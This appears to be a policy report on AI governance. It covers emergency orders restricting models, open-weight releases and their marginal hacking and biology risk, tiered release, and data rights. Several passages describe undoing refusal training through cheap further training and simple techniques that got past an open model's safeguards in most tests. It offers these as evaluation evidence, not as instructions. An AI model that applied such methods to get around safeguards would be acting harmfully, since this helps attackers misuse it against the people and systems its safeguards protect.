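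The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would give the commerce secretary limited power to restrict AI models. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the secretary could suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order would expire after 45 days and a full order after 90, and the secretary could renew a full order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Trahan says oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026).

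These limits still allow long bans. An emergency order followed by a full one could last 135 days, more than seven times as long as the June order, before the secretary needed a new finding. Unlike in June, the secretary would have to give reasons that a judge could test.

Published reasons also need a common standard. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners that grades a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. The companies benefit from low scores, so a regulator would have to run its own tests and set its own cut-offs. But with a shared scale, Commerce would at least have had to explain in June which score it disputed.

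The main objection is that emergency powers outlast emergencies. When the law behind American export controls lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls going by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018. A secretary who can renew a 90-day order may keep finding reasons to do so, and judges often defer to the government on national security, especially when it relies on secret evidence.

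Officials who can approve or block a model can also pressure its developer without issuing a formal order. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, which might begin with safety and end with control over what a model may say. It compares this to Beijing's veto over AI products. A court can overturn an order, but it will probably never see an informal request that a company grants to avoid one. Supporters of approval power therefore need a rule that officials disclose informal requests too. Opponents need to explain what would stop another secret letter, because the Commerce Department already has the power it used in June.

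### How allies and China read such orders

The June order applied to allies and adversaries alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but British nationals lost access along with all other foreign nationals three days after the launch. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners under the framework. The European Union declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Britain did not respond. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a Middle Eastern think tank, said the voluntary framework "did not stay voluntary for long".

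A foreign hospital or ministry that builds its systems on an American model now has to consider that Washington could suddenly cut off its access. It could pay for a domestic model instead, or run an open-weight one that nobody can withdraw. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Trump's AI framework does not restrict them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that this could give Chinese developers a boost. The framework relies on companies wanting to please the US government, which Moonshot and Alibaba have little reason to do.

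Analysts disagree about how this affects the race. Stratfor, a geopolitical intelligence firm, warns in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on release could slow American companies and help Chinese ones win foreign customers. Slower release might also reduce the pressure to cut corners, if companies used the time for testing. But Beijing has little reason to see the June order as restraint, because American organisations got Mythos 5 back first and the order never required Anthropic to stop developing stronger models. A Chinese planner could easily conclude that Washington regards the best models as national assets and wants foreigners to go without them. In Katzke and Futerman's game, a state benefits from holding back only if it thinks its rival may do the same, and restrictions by nationality give no such reassurance.

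### Scores

The first row describes the arrangement of late 2026, which had secret criteria, partners chosen with officials, and the threat of an export order. The second assumes a statute with published criteria, written reasons, expiry dates and full court review. The statute would also require officials to disclose informal requests. It would let any customer who met published security conditions buy an approved model, and no group could keep early access for more than 60 days.

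| Design | Concentration of power | Catastrophic misuse | Great-power racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at official discretion | −2 (medium confidence) | +1 (low) | −1 (low) |
| Approval under published criteria, with court review and wide access | −1 to +1 (low) | +1 (medium) | 0 (low) |

If officials can approve or block models at their own discretion, the release decision moves from a few companies to a few officials, whom outsiders can check even less. Published criteria and court review could make the policy reduce concentration of power on net, because neither a chief executive nor a minister could then decide alone. The score for this effect is a range because critics such as the James Madison Institute expect any approval power to grow, whatever limits Congress sets.

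Both designs can limit misuse by delaying access to a truly dangerous closed model while defenders prepare, but neither covers models whose weights are already public. Statutory approval deserves more confidence because it would require officials to compare a model with existing tools, and would let more defenders use the model. On racing, sudden bans on foreigners increase distrust. A predictable process would do less harm, but without an agreement with China it would do little to slow either side.

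The discretionary design's concentration score would rise to −1 if the White House published its approval records and they showed that companies in dispute with the administration had waited no longer than others. The statutory design's concentration score would depend on how the court handled the first contested order. It would be +1 if the court examined the evidence and overturned a weak order, and −1 if the court accepted the government's word without examining the evidence.

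## Does publishing model weights spread power at the price of more misuse?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor officials can decide who uses the model. An order like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Supporters of open weights value this as protection against powerful companies and governments, while critics fear that criminals and terrorists will misuse the copies. How much a release spreads power and adds danger depends on how capable the model is and on what people could already download.

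### What a developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never again watch for misuse, repair safeguards, choose customers or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute. People can copy the file, share it and run it on private machines that no one monitors.

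Once a model's weights are published, the main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can undo this training by training the model a little further on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese open-weight models, puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of compute.

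Attackers may not need to spend even that. In August 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones. But UK AISI, which doesn't sell models, also met little resistance from open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers tried again.

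*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a safeguard meant to survive this kind of tampering: removing text about dangerous biology from the training data, so that an attacker would have little dangerous knowledge to unlock. Models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on the filtered text, resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of material related to biological threats. That was more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood, and the models did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or let them look up.

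Filtering training data works better against biological misuse than against hacking. A developer can leave out some virology papers without making the model much worse at most work, but finding software flaws takes the same knowledge as writing software.

Later training can also add abilities that a model lacked at release. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it published in June, and attributed all the gains to further training. Anyone with enough chips and skill could have tried to improve GLM-5.2 in the same way.

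### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models always trail closed ones by some months, defenders can use the best closed models to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to download. UK AISI measured this lag for hacking by matching each open model to an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases.

One set of tests had 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model attempted each task five times. The other tests used simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. In the test UK AISI describes most fully, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times.

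The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2's overall ability as well as its hacking in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

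| Open model | Test | Closest earlier closed model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Building exploits | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 to 5 |

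UK AISI estimates that open models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It warned that the July result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on exploits within five months, which suggests that the gap has not widened since.

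GLM-5.3 looked weaker in tests by the security firm Irregular, where it completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). That was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones. Results also vary between developers. In July the British and American testers jointly found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was well below the newest frontier models at hacking (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

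UK AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks to test on. No one defends the simulated networks, so success there is weak evidence that an attack on a well-guarded bank would work. However, the testers did not tune the open models for the tasks, so they probably slightly underestimated what a determined attacker could do with them.

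Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months also leaves out price. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 71 DeepSeek runs cost about as much as one Opus run. If each of those 71 runs had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 76%. Repeated attempts are less useful against a defended network, where each failure may raise an alarm, but an attacker searching for flaws in a copy of some software can keep trying for as long as the budget allows.

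### Marginal risk in practice

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. Estimating the harm without it requires knowing what attackers would use instead, including the internet, closed models whose safeguards they can get around, and other open models. A release that would have been reckless in April can add little danger in September if someone else has published an equally capable model in between.

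For biology, the closest evidence is a 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices used leading closed models with the safety filters switched off. Those models are a reasonable proxy for an open model whose refusals have been removed. They did not clearly help the novices complete the core tasks, so publishing a model of that quality probably adds little risk from novices. But later models are more capable, and trained biologists may benefit more. UK AISI also cautions that its results on hacking can't be applied to other abilities.

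For hacking, GLM-5.3 probably added more. Before August, an attacker who wanted exploits of that quality needed either access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted, or a way around a newer model's safeguards. Afterwards, the attacker needed only to download GLM-5.3's weights and rent the chips to run it.

There is little evidence of real harm. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the case for banning open models is weaker because no one had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. But that was less than six weeks after the weights came out, and victims often don't know which tools an intruder used.

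In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on an older open DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. The breaches suggest that attackers will use such models, but they don't show how much risk publishing weights adds. An attacker can run a DeepSeek model through the company's paid service as well as from a downloaded copy, and a capable criminal might have broken in with older tools.

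Releasing weights also helps defenders. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, including the many organisations outside Project Glasswing. The benefit is greatest when owners can fix their software quickly. A hospital gains little from learning about a new flaw in machines that nobody updates.

When developers test the marginal risk of one release at a time, they can miss risk that builds up across releases. If each open model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the model before it did, each increase looks minor, but ten of them multiply the chance of success by about 2.6. To catch this, regulators would need to compare new models with those available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest rival.

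### Who gains power from open weights?

Closed models let a few companies refuse customers, raise prices and switch a product off. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to the news site Newsroom America (2026). A ministry or newspaper with its own copy of the weights can keep using the model whatever Washington or the developer decides. Researchers can also examine an open model's internals without the company's permission, which makes some hidden faults easier to find.

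Downloading a large model's weights costs almost nothing, but running the model costs much more. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3's base model has 700 billion weights, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the model at 320 billion. At one byte per weight, the larger figure takes up 700 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can hold that and have some memory left for computation. At the price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the server costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year.

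A university, a city government or a medium-sized firm can afford this. Most individuals can't afford it for a year, but a day costs only $384, which a small criminal gang could also pay. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies on a research problem, still takes a large data centre. Open weights therefore weaken the companies that own models more than those that own chips. Nvidia and the big cloud providers get paid whichever model a customer runs, which may help explain why Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls for more American open models while Anthropic's Dario Amodei urges caution.

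A copy of today's model also doesn't let its holder build the next one. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million at the same chip price, so most users depend on some developer for improvements. The strongest models remain closed. In October, the top eight models ranked by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, were all closed. A company that publishes an older model and keeps its newest for itself still has the exclusive lead that Forethought's coup scenarios depend on, although open rivals a few months behind limit how large that lead can grow.

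Open weights also remove one check on governments. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War arose because a company could object to how the military used its models. An army that runs a downloaded model doesn't need any company's agreement, so releasing weights can weaken a firm's power over the public while strengthening a state's.

### Does dependence move to China?

Many American companies now build on Chinese open models. The House Homeland Security Committee and a partner examined three of them: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Much of the appeal is the lower price. UK AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both models always solved. It paid $15.17 per task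 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 in one pair, and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro in another.

The committee compares this to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment in rural phone networks, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. A model can be harder to trace than a radio mast because developers adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests miss. A planted loyalty like those Forethought fears would be an extreme example.

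The comparison with Huawei has limits. A model that a company runs on its own servers doesn't need to send anything back to its developer, and the developer can't switch it off. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell it. A customer can hire any of several hosting companies to run it, or swap it for another model, though the committee says swapping can take months.

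Dependence on Chinese developers is more likely to arise through later versions of their models. The committee found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing restricted access, American firms would keep the copies they had but lose the improvements. They would have to pay Chinese developers, return to American closed models or keep using an ageing model. Chinese developers would gain some power over foreign customers, but less than the owner of a closed model has over its customers.

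### Chinese strategy and the race

Publishing model weights serves several Chinese interests. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". According to the House committee, researchers at a state academy described a strategy of making foreign users dependent through cheap exports. State investment funds, state shareholders and subsidised computing power help developers bear heavy losses. Publishing also suits companies short of chips, because foreign customers supply the chips to run the models.

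Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights and proposes a safe harbour for American ones, a legal rule that protects companies from certain claims if they meet stated conditions. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress on 1 September, aims to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committee's recommendations also begin with building an American alternative.

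In *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times attributed the bill to American anxiety about China's rise and accused Washington of turning technology into a geopolitical battleground. It also contrasted Chinese openness with the handful of Silicon Valley companies that control closed models. It did not mention that Beijing may be considering restrictions of its own.

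Supporters of American open models want ministries, schools and start-ups abroad to build on American technology. Competing for users in this way is less dangerous than racing to build a decisive weapon first. If American models only matched Chinese ones that anyone could already download, Chinese developers would learn little from them.

Publishing the best American model would have a larger effect. Chinese developers could study it, adapt it and train their own systems on it without having to distill it through customer accounts. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of 0.4 and a hostility of 0.5 give a 20% chance of disaster. If publication halves the lead, that chance rises to 60%.

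Publication might also reduce hostility, since a state that can run its rival's best model has less reason to fear a secret weapon. In the same example, hostility would have to halve too for the danger to stay the same. A single release seems unlikely to achieve that between governments that already distrust each other over Taiwan and trade. But openness does help each side understand the other's published work. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models, American officials would lose evidence that China is not pursuing a secret lead.

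### Could a ban work?

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper explaining it. Bernstein sued. According to Lawfare, a national security law publication, a federal district court held that both were speech and that the licence rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A prior restraint blocks speech before it is published, and American courts rarely allow one.

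The controls were also easy to get around. In 1995 the creator of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers abroad later scanned such books and rebuilt the software. Companies exported products weakened to use 40-bit keys, which have only about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a French student broke one of these keys in eight days in 1995. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, before the appeals in Bernstein's case produced a final ruling.

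Model weights differ from encryption code in ways that affect how practical controls are and how strong the case for them is. Any competent programmer could write encryption software, but few companies can train a frontier model, so officials would know whom to regulate. Encryption mainly protects people, while a model that writes exploits can be used for defense or attack. Printing the weights in a book, as was done with encryption code to get around export controls, would be impractical. At two characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page, 700 billion weights would fill about 470 million pages.

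The size and unreadability of weights also weaken the claim that they are speech. The Bernstein court stressed that source code is a language people read, but no one can read a message in billions of numbers. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. A court could treat weights the same way. A different Lawfare article argues the opposite, that language models consist of expressive material and deserve the strongest protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. In older film censorship cases, such protections included a short deadline, quick review by a judge and a duty on the government to justify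 its refusal.

Even a lawful ban would have limited reach. Congress could forbid American companies to publish dangerous models, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) would keep publishing theirs. Forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would reduce dependence on China but wouldn't affect criminals. Congress could also make American hosting sites remove a model, but copies would remain elsewhere. Zhipu is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that restricts what Americans may sell to the company and did not stop anyone from downloading its model.

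Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Two plausible chokepoints are the moment before an American developer publishes model weights and the large cloud companies that rent out the chips needed to run a big model. Cloud companies could check who their customers are, but they could not see models running on privately owned machines.

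The US government has so far avoided a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes its approach as a mix of limits on government purchasing, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors. A general ban would worry allies that want control over their own technology. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) considers how a ban would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its own digital systems.

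### Releasing in tiers by tested danger

A developer can also decide model by model how to release weights, as Z.ai recently did with GLM-5.3. On 14 August Z.ai announced the model, warned that it was unusually good at hacking and held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, then let anyone download them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models, with no set end date, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

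Two weeks is little time to find and repair flaws across the world's software, but Z.ai's decision matters because a Chinese company publicly accepted that some models are too dangerous to publish immediately. Chinese banks and hospitals are vulnerable to the same criminals as American ones, so the two governments might find it easier to agree on a minimum delay before publishing dangerous models than on a limit on training.

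A stricter system would have testers remove a model's refusals before testing it, since attackers will do the same. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models. It trained copies of them further to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared the copies with existing open and closed models. The copies were still weaker than OpenAI's o3 model and added little to what other open models could do, which contributed to the decision to publish.

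Testers could then sort models into tiers:

- If the altered copy adds little to what people can already download, the developer publishes immediately.
- If it adds a serious hacking ability, vetted defenders get it first and the public gets the weights after a delay long enough to repair the most important software.
- If it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the developer keeps the weights closed until defences improve, because a few months are unlikely to produce and distribute a vaccine.

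Under these tiers, the length of the delay would depend on when other developers publish comparable models. If American companies waited a year while Chinese ones published equally capable models after five months, the last seven months of waiting would protect almost nobody. A shorter delay would reduce openness only a little and still give defenders time to prepare when the American model would have been first. The tests need an independent judge, because developers that profit from openness will tend to find little danger and their closed competitors more.

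### Scores

The policy in the first row encourages American developers to publish the weights of their strongest models at launch. Under the policy in the second row, they wait at least six months after a model's closed launch and publish only if independent tests on an altered copy show that it adds little to what existing open models allow.

| Design | Concentration of power | Catastrophic misuse | Great-power racing |
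|---|---|---|---|
| Release at the frontier | +2 (low confidence) | −2 (medium) | −1 to +1 (low) |
| Release after six months and testing | +1 (low) | 0 (low) | 0 (low) |

Publishing the weights of frontier models would end exclusive access to those models, which Forethought describes as one of the main routes to a coup. Confidence that this would spread power is low, because chip owners could still do far more with the weights than anyone else, and companies could keep their newest systems unreleased. Publishing weights after a delay would preserve the period of exclusive access but give users more choice of supplier, including an alternative to Chinese models.

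Publishing weights at launch clearly worsens misuse because defenders lose the months they now have to prepare, and more people could use a new ability to attack as soon as it appears. Testing and delay remove most of that added danger, as long as regulators also compare models with a baseline from a fixed date. People disagree about whether releasing frontier models would speed China up more than it would reassure Beijing. Releasing an older American model that adds little to existing open ones would affect the race much less.

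The misuse score for frontier release would rise to −1 if investigators had tied no major attack to GLM-5.3, or to any open model at least as good at hacking, by the end of 2027. The concentration score for delayed release would fall to 0 if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models. Open models would then fall further behind, fewer American models would pass the test, and too few would be published under the policy to give users much choice.

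## Can rights over data weaken the largest developers?

Published weights let people run a finished model, but training a competing one also requires data, and the largest developers have more of it than newcomers do. Legal rules on data can reduce that advantage or protect it. Creators may have a right to refuse developers the use of their work or to charge for it, but charging can protect big technology companies from smaller competitors. Users may have a right to move their own data to another company. Courts can also order a dominant firm to share its data with rivals, which helps smaller competitors enter the market.

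### Paying creators for training

In the United States, copyright owners have the exclusive right to copy their works. Developers copy books and articles to train their models, so they rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. If training is fair use, copyright owners cannot refuse it or charge for it.

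The largest test is a group of lawsuits in New York by the *New York Times*, other publishers and authors against OpenAI. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting in early November for a ruling that could decide the question without a trial. The US government has sided with OpenAI. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that learning statistical patterns from articles serves a different purpose from informing or entertaining readers. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, replies that a market for training licences already exists, so copying without a licence costs owners sales.

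Authors have already won money from Anthropic, but on narrower grounds. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The settlement covered the piracy and was not a licence fee. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that had bought and scanned the same books would have owed the authors nothing more.

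The right to refuse can also stop a small company from challenging a large one. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to sell a cheaper alternative to Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross obtained Westlaw content through a contractor after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. The contractor's staff had written training questions from Westlaw's summaries of court rulings.

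Ross shut down its product in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, and lost on appeal in September 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the court saw the same purpose in both products, helping researchers find relevant law. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, but used the summaries because they were quicker. The ruling was the first from an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, but it doesn't settle the OpenAI cases because Ross's system only retrieved passages and didn't generate text.

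In the EU, by contrast, the 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining unless the owner opts out. An owner who opts out can then refuse permission or charge for it.

### The same fee on two budgets

Suppose a collecting society sold one licence covering most published text for $60 million a year. The licence would take 0.3% of the budget of a developer that spends $20 billion a year, and 30% of the budget of one that spends $200 million. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $139 million at the chip price assumed earlier, so a smaller developer that paid for both would have about $1 million left for everything else, including staff and failed experiments.

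These figures are invented, but any flat fee has this effect. The Department of Justice makes the same argument in court, warning that only the largest technology companies might have the capital to pay, which would leave them with an oligopoly. The argument is sound for flat fees but much weaker for fees that rise with a developer's size. If the society charged each developer 0.3% of its budget, the small developer would pay $600,000 instead of $60 million. The society would collect $60.6 million, about half of the $120 million that the flat fee would bring in if both developers could pay it. Charging both about 0.6% would make up the difference, and the small developer would still owe only about $1.2 million. The White House has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing, while suggesting that the law should leave open when developers need a licence.

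A fairer price would not have helped Ross, because Thomson Reuters did not want to license a competitor. A rich developer could also pay an owner for an exclusive licence. Some firms barely need to buy data. LawAI points out that Google, for example, is a data supplier through YouTube, as well as a cloud provider and a model developer.

However, payment rights move some money and bargaining power from developers to outsiders, and they let courts examine how developers got their data. Such rights can also restrain firms that competition would not. Clearview AI, for example, agreed to a $50 million settlement after people sued over photographs it had scraped, under Illinois's biometric privacy law and similar laws elsewhere.

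### Taking your data to a competitor

Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has let people obtain the personal data they gave a company, in a format that another company's computers can read. Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act has also required the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to give users free, continuous access to the data their activity generates, and to pass that data to a service the user chooses.

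For an AI assistant, data portability could mean moving years of conversations and saved preferences so that the new assistant doesn't start from nothing. That makes leaving easier, which limits how badly a company can treat its users. Portability does much less to help a rival train a model. If 1% of a company's 100 million users moved their histories, the rival would gain a million histories, and the company would still have its copies of all 100 million, except where users also asked it to delete them. Users might also move to another large developer. The first list of gatekeeper services covered search engines, browsers and social networks but no AI chatbot.

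### Ordering Google to share

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but in September 2025 he ordered it to give "qualified competitors" parts of its search index (the catalogue of web pages behind its results) and some data on how users respond to those results.

This matters for AI because chatbots search the web to answer questions about recent events, and data on users' clicks show which pages answered a question well. A newcomer needs many users to collect much of this data, but it struggles to attract them without good results. Google's data would let the newcomer start improving its results before it has many users, so forced sharing makes it easier to enter the market, whereas a licence fee makes it harder.

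Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the part of the judgment that lets Google keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In October Google asked the court to throw out the finding, which would also remove the basis for data sharing. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly requested a hearing as soon as 9 December. In the trial court, Google says enforcers want measures that go beyond Mehta's order.

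Even if the order survives, the companies that benefit may not be small. OpenAI could use Google's data just as well as a start-up could, and it has far more money to exploit it. The enforcers also help decide who qualifies and can reject a company as a national security risk. Data sharing therefore gives officials some of the discretion that made the June order against Anthropic worrying.

Sharing search records can also expose the people who made the searches. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with the users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Careful anonymisation reduces this risk but makes the data less useful to rivals.

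### What opening Bell's patents did

The best evidence on forced sharing comes from the Bell System, AT&T's American telephone monopoly. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. In January 1956 the two sides agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric, but Bell had to license its roughly 7,800 existing patents to American companies for free and stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications.

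Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect through patent citations, which acknowledge earlier work. They compared how often other companies cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents that the decree did not affect. In the first five years, inventions building on Bell's patents rose by about 17%, mainly because of young and small companies.

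The gain from the free licences came entirely from outside the telephone equipment business, in markets that Bell could not close to newcomers. In telephone equipment, Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric, so a newcomer with free use of the patents had almost no one to sell to.

In search, the payments to Apple play a similar role. A rival with Google's data may build a better search engine, but it will struggle to reach iPhone users if Google can outbid it to be the default. The judgment against Google goes further than the Bell decree by barring exclusive deals, but it still allows other payments, which the enforcers are challenging on appeal. If the Bell pattern holds, data sharing will do more for new AI services than for traditional search engines.

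The comparison is imperfect. Patents are public, so Bell's rivals could already read about the inventions and needed only permission to use them. Google's data are secret and go out of date, so rivals need regular deliveries, which gives Google many chances to delay.

### Restricting hazardous biological data

Biosecurity researchers have proposed sorting biological data by how dangerous they are, as laboratories already do with viruses and bacteria, and keeping the most dangerous data in secure systems that only approved scientists can use. Their main concern is data showing which genetic changes help a virus spread or escape immunity. Specialised biology models trained on enough such data might help design a more dangerous virus.

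Although framed as data governance, these proposals are access limits like those on Mythos 5. Fewer people could train a dangerous model, and someone would decide who they were. Unlike a developer's own filtering of training data, the proposals also bind people who train an open-weight model further. The Arc Institute, a Californian research centre, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for its genetic model Evo 2, but anyone can download those sequences from public databases and train the model on them.

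A restriction therefore works best on data that nobody has published yet, but it is hard to decide quickly who should get that data. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board reversed itself within months, after the researchers revised their papers, and the journals published in full. One reason for the reversal was that no system existed for sending the details only to people who needed them.

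The effect on concentration of power depends on how much data a government restricts. A narrow list of restricted data leaves ordinary biology data open and affects few laboratories. A broad list would hurt small universities most, because they would lose public data and have less money to produce their own.

### Would copyright hand the lead to China?

In 2025 OpenAI urged the Trump administration to treat training as fair use, calling this essential to the American lead over China, as TechSpot reported. The Department of Justice now similarly argues that licence fees would put American companies behind competitors in countries that don't consistently respect American copyright. But it takes no position on whether paid licensing would threaten the industry's survival.

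A licence fee alone is unlikely to decide the race. In the example, it costs the large developer 0.3% of its budget. Even a one-time payment the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement would be 7.5% of that budget. The gap in chips is much larger, with Huawei producing about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Damages for past copying are a more serious threat. American law generally allows a copyright owner to claim between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. If all 10.8 million works in the New York cases qualified and the publishers won, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. At the $3,000 that Anthropic paid per book, the bill would be $32.4 billion. Many works may not qualify, and publishers that want licence income have little reason to bankrupt the developers that would pay it. Congress could also answer most of the racing argument by capping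 damages for past training while keeping copyright owners' right to payment for future use.

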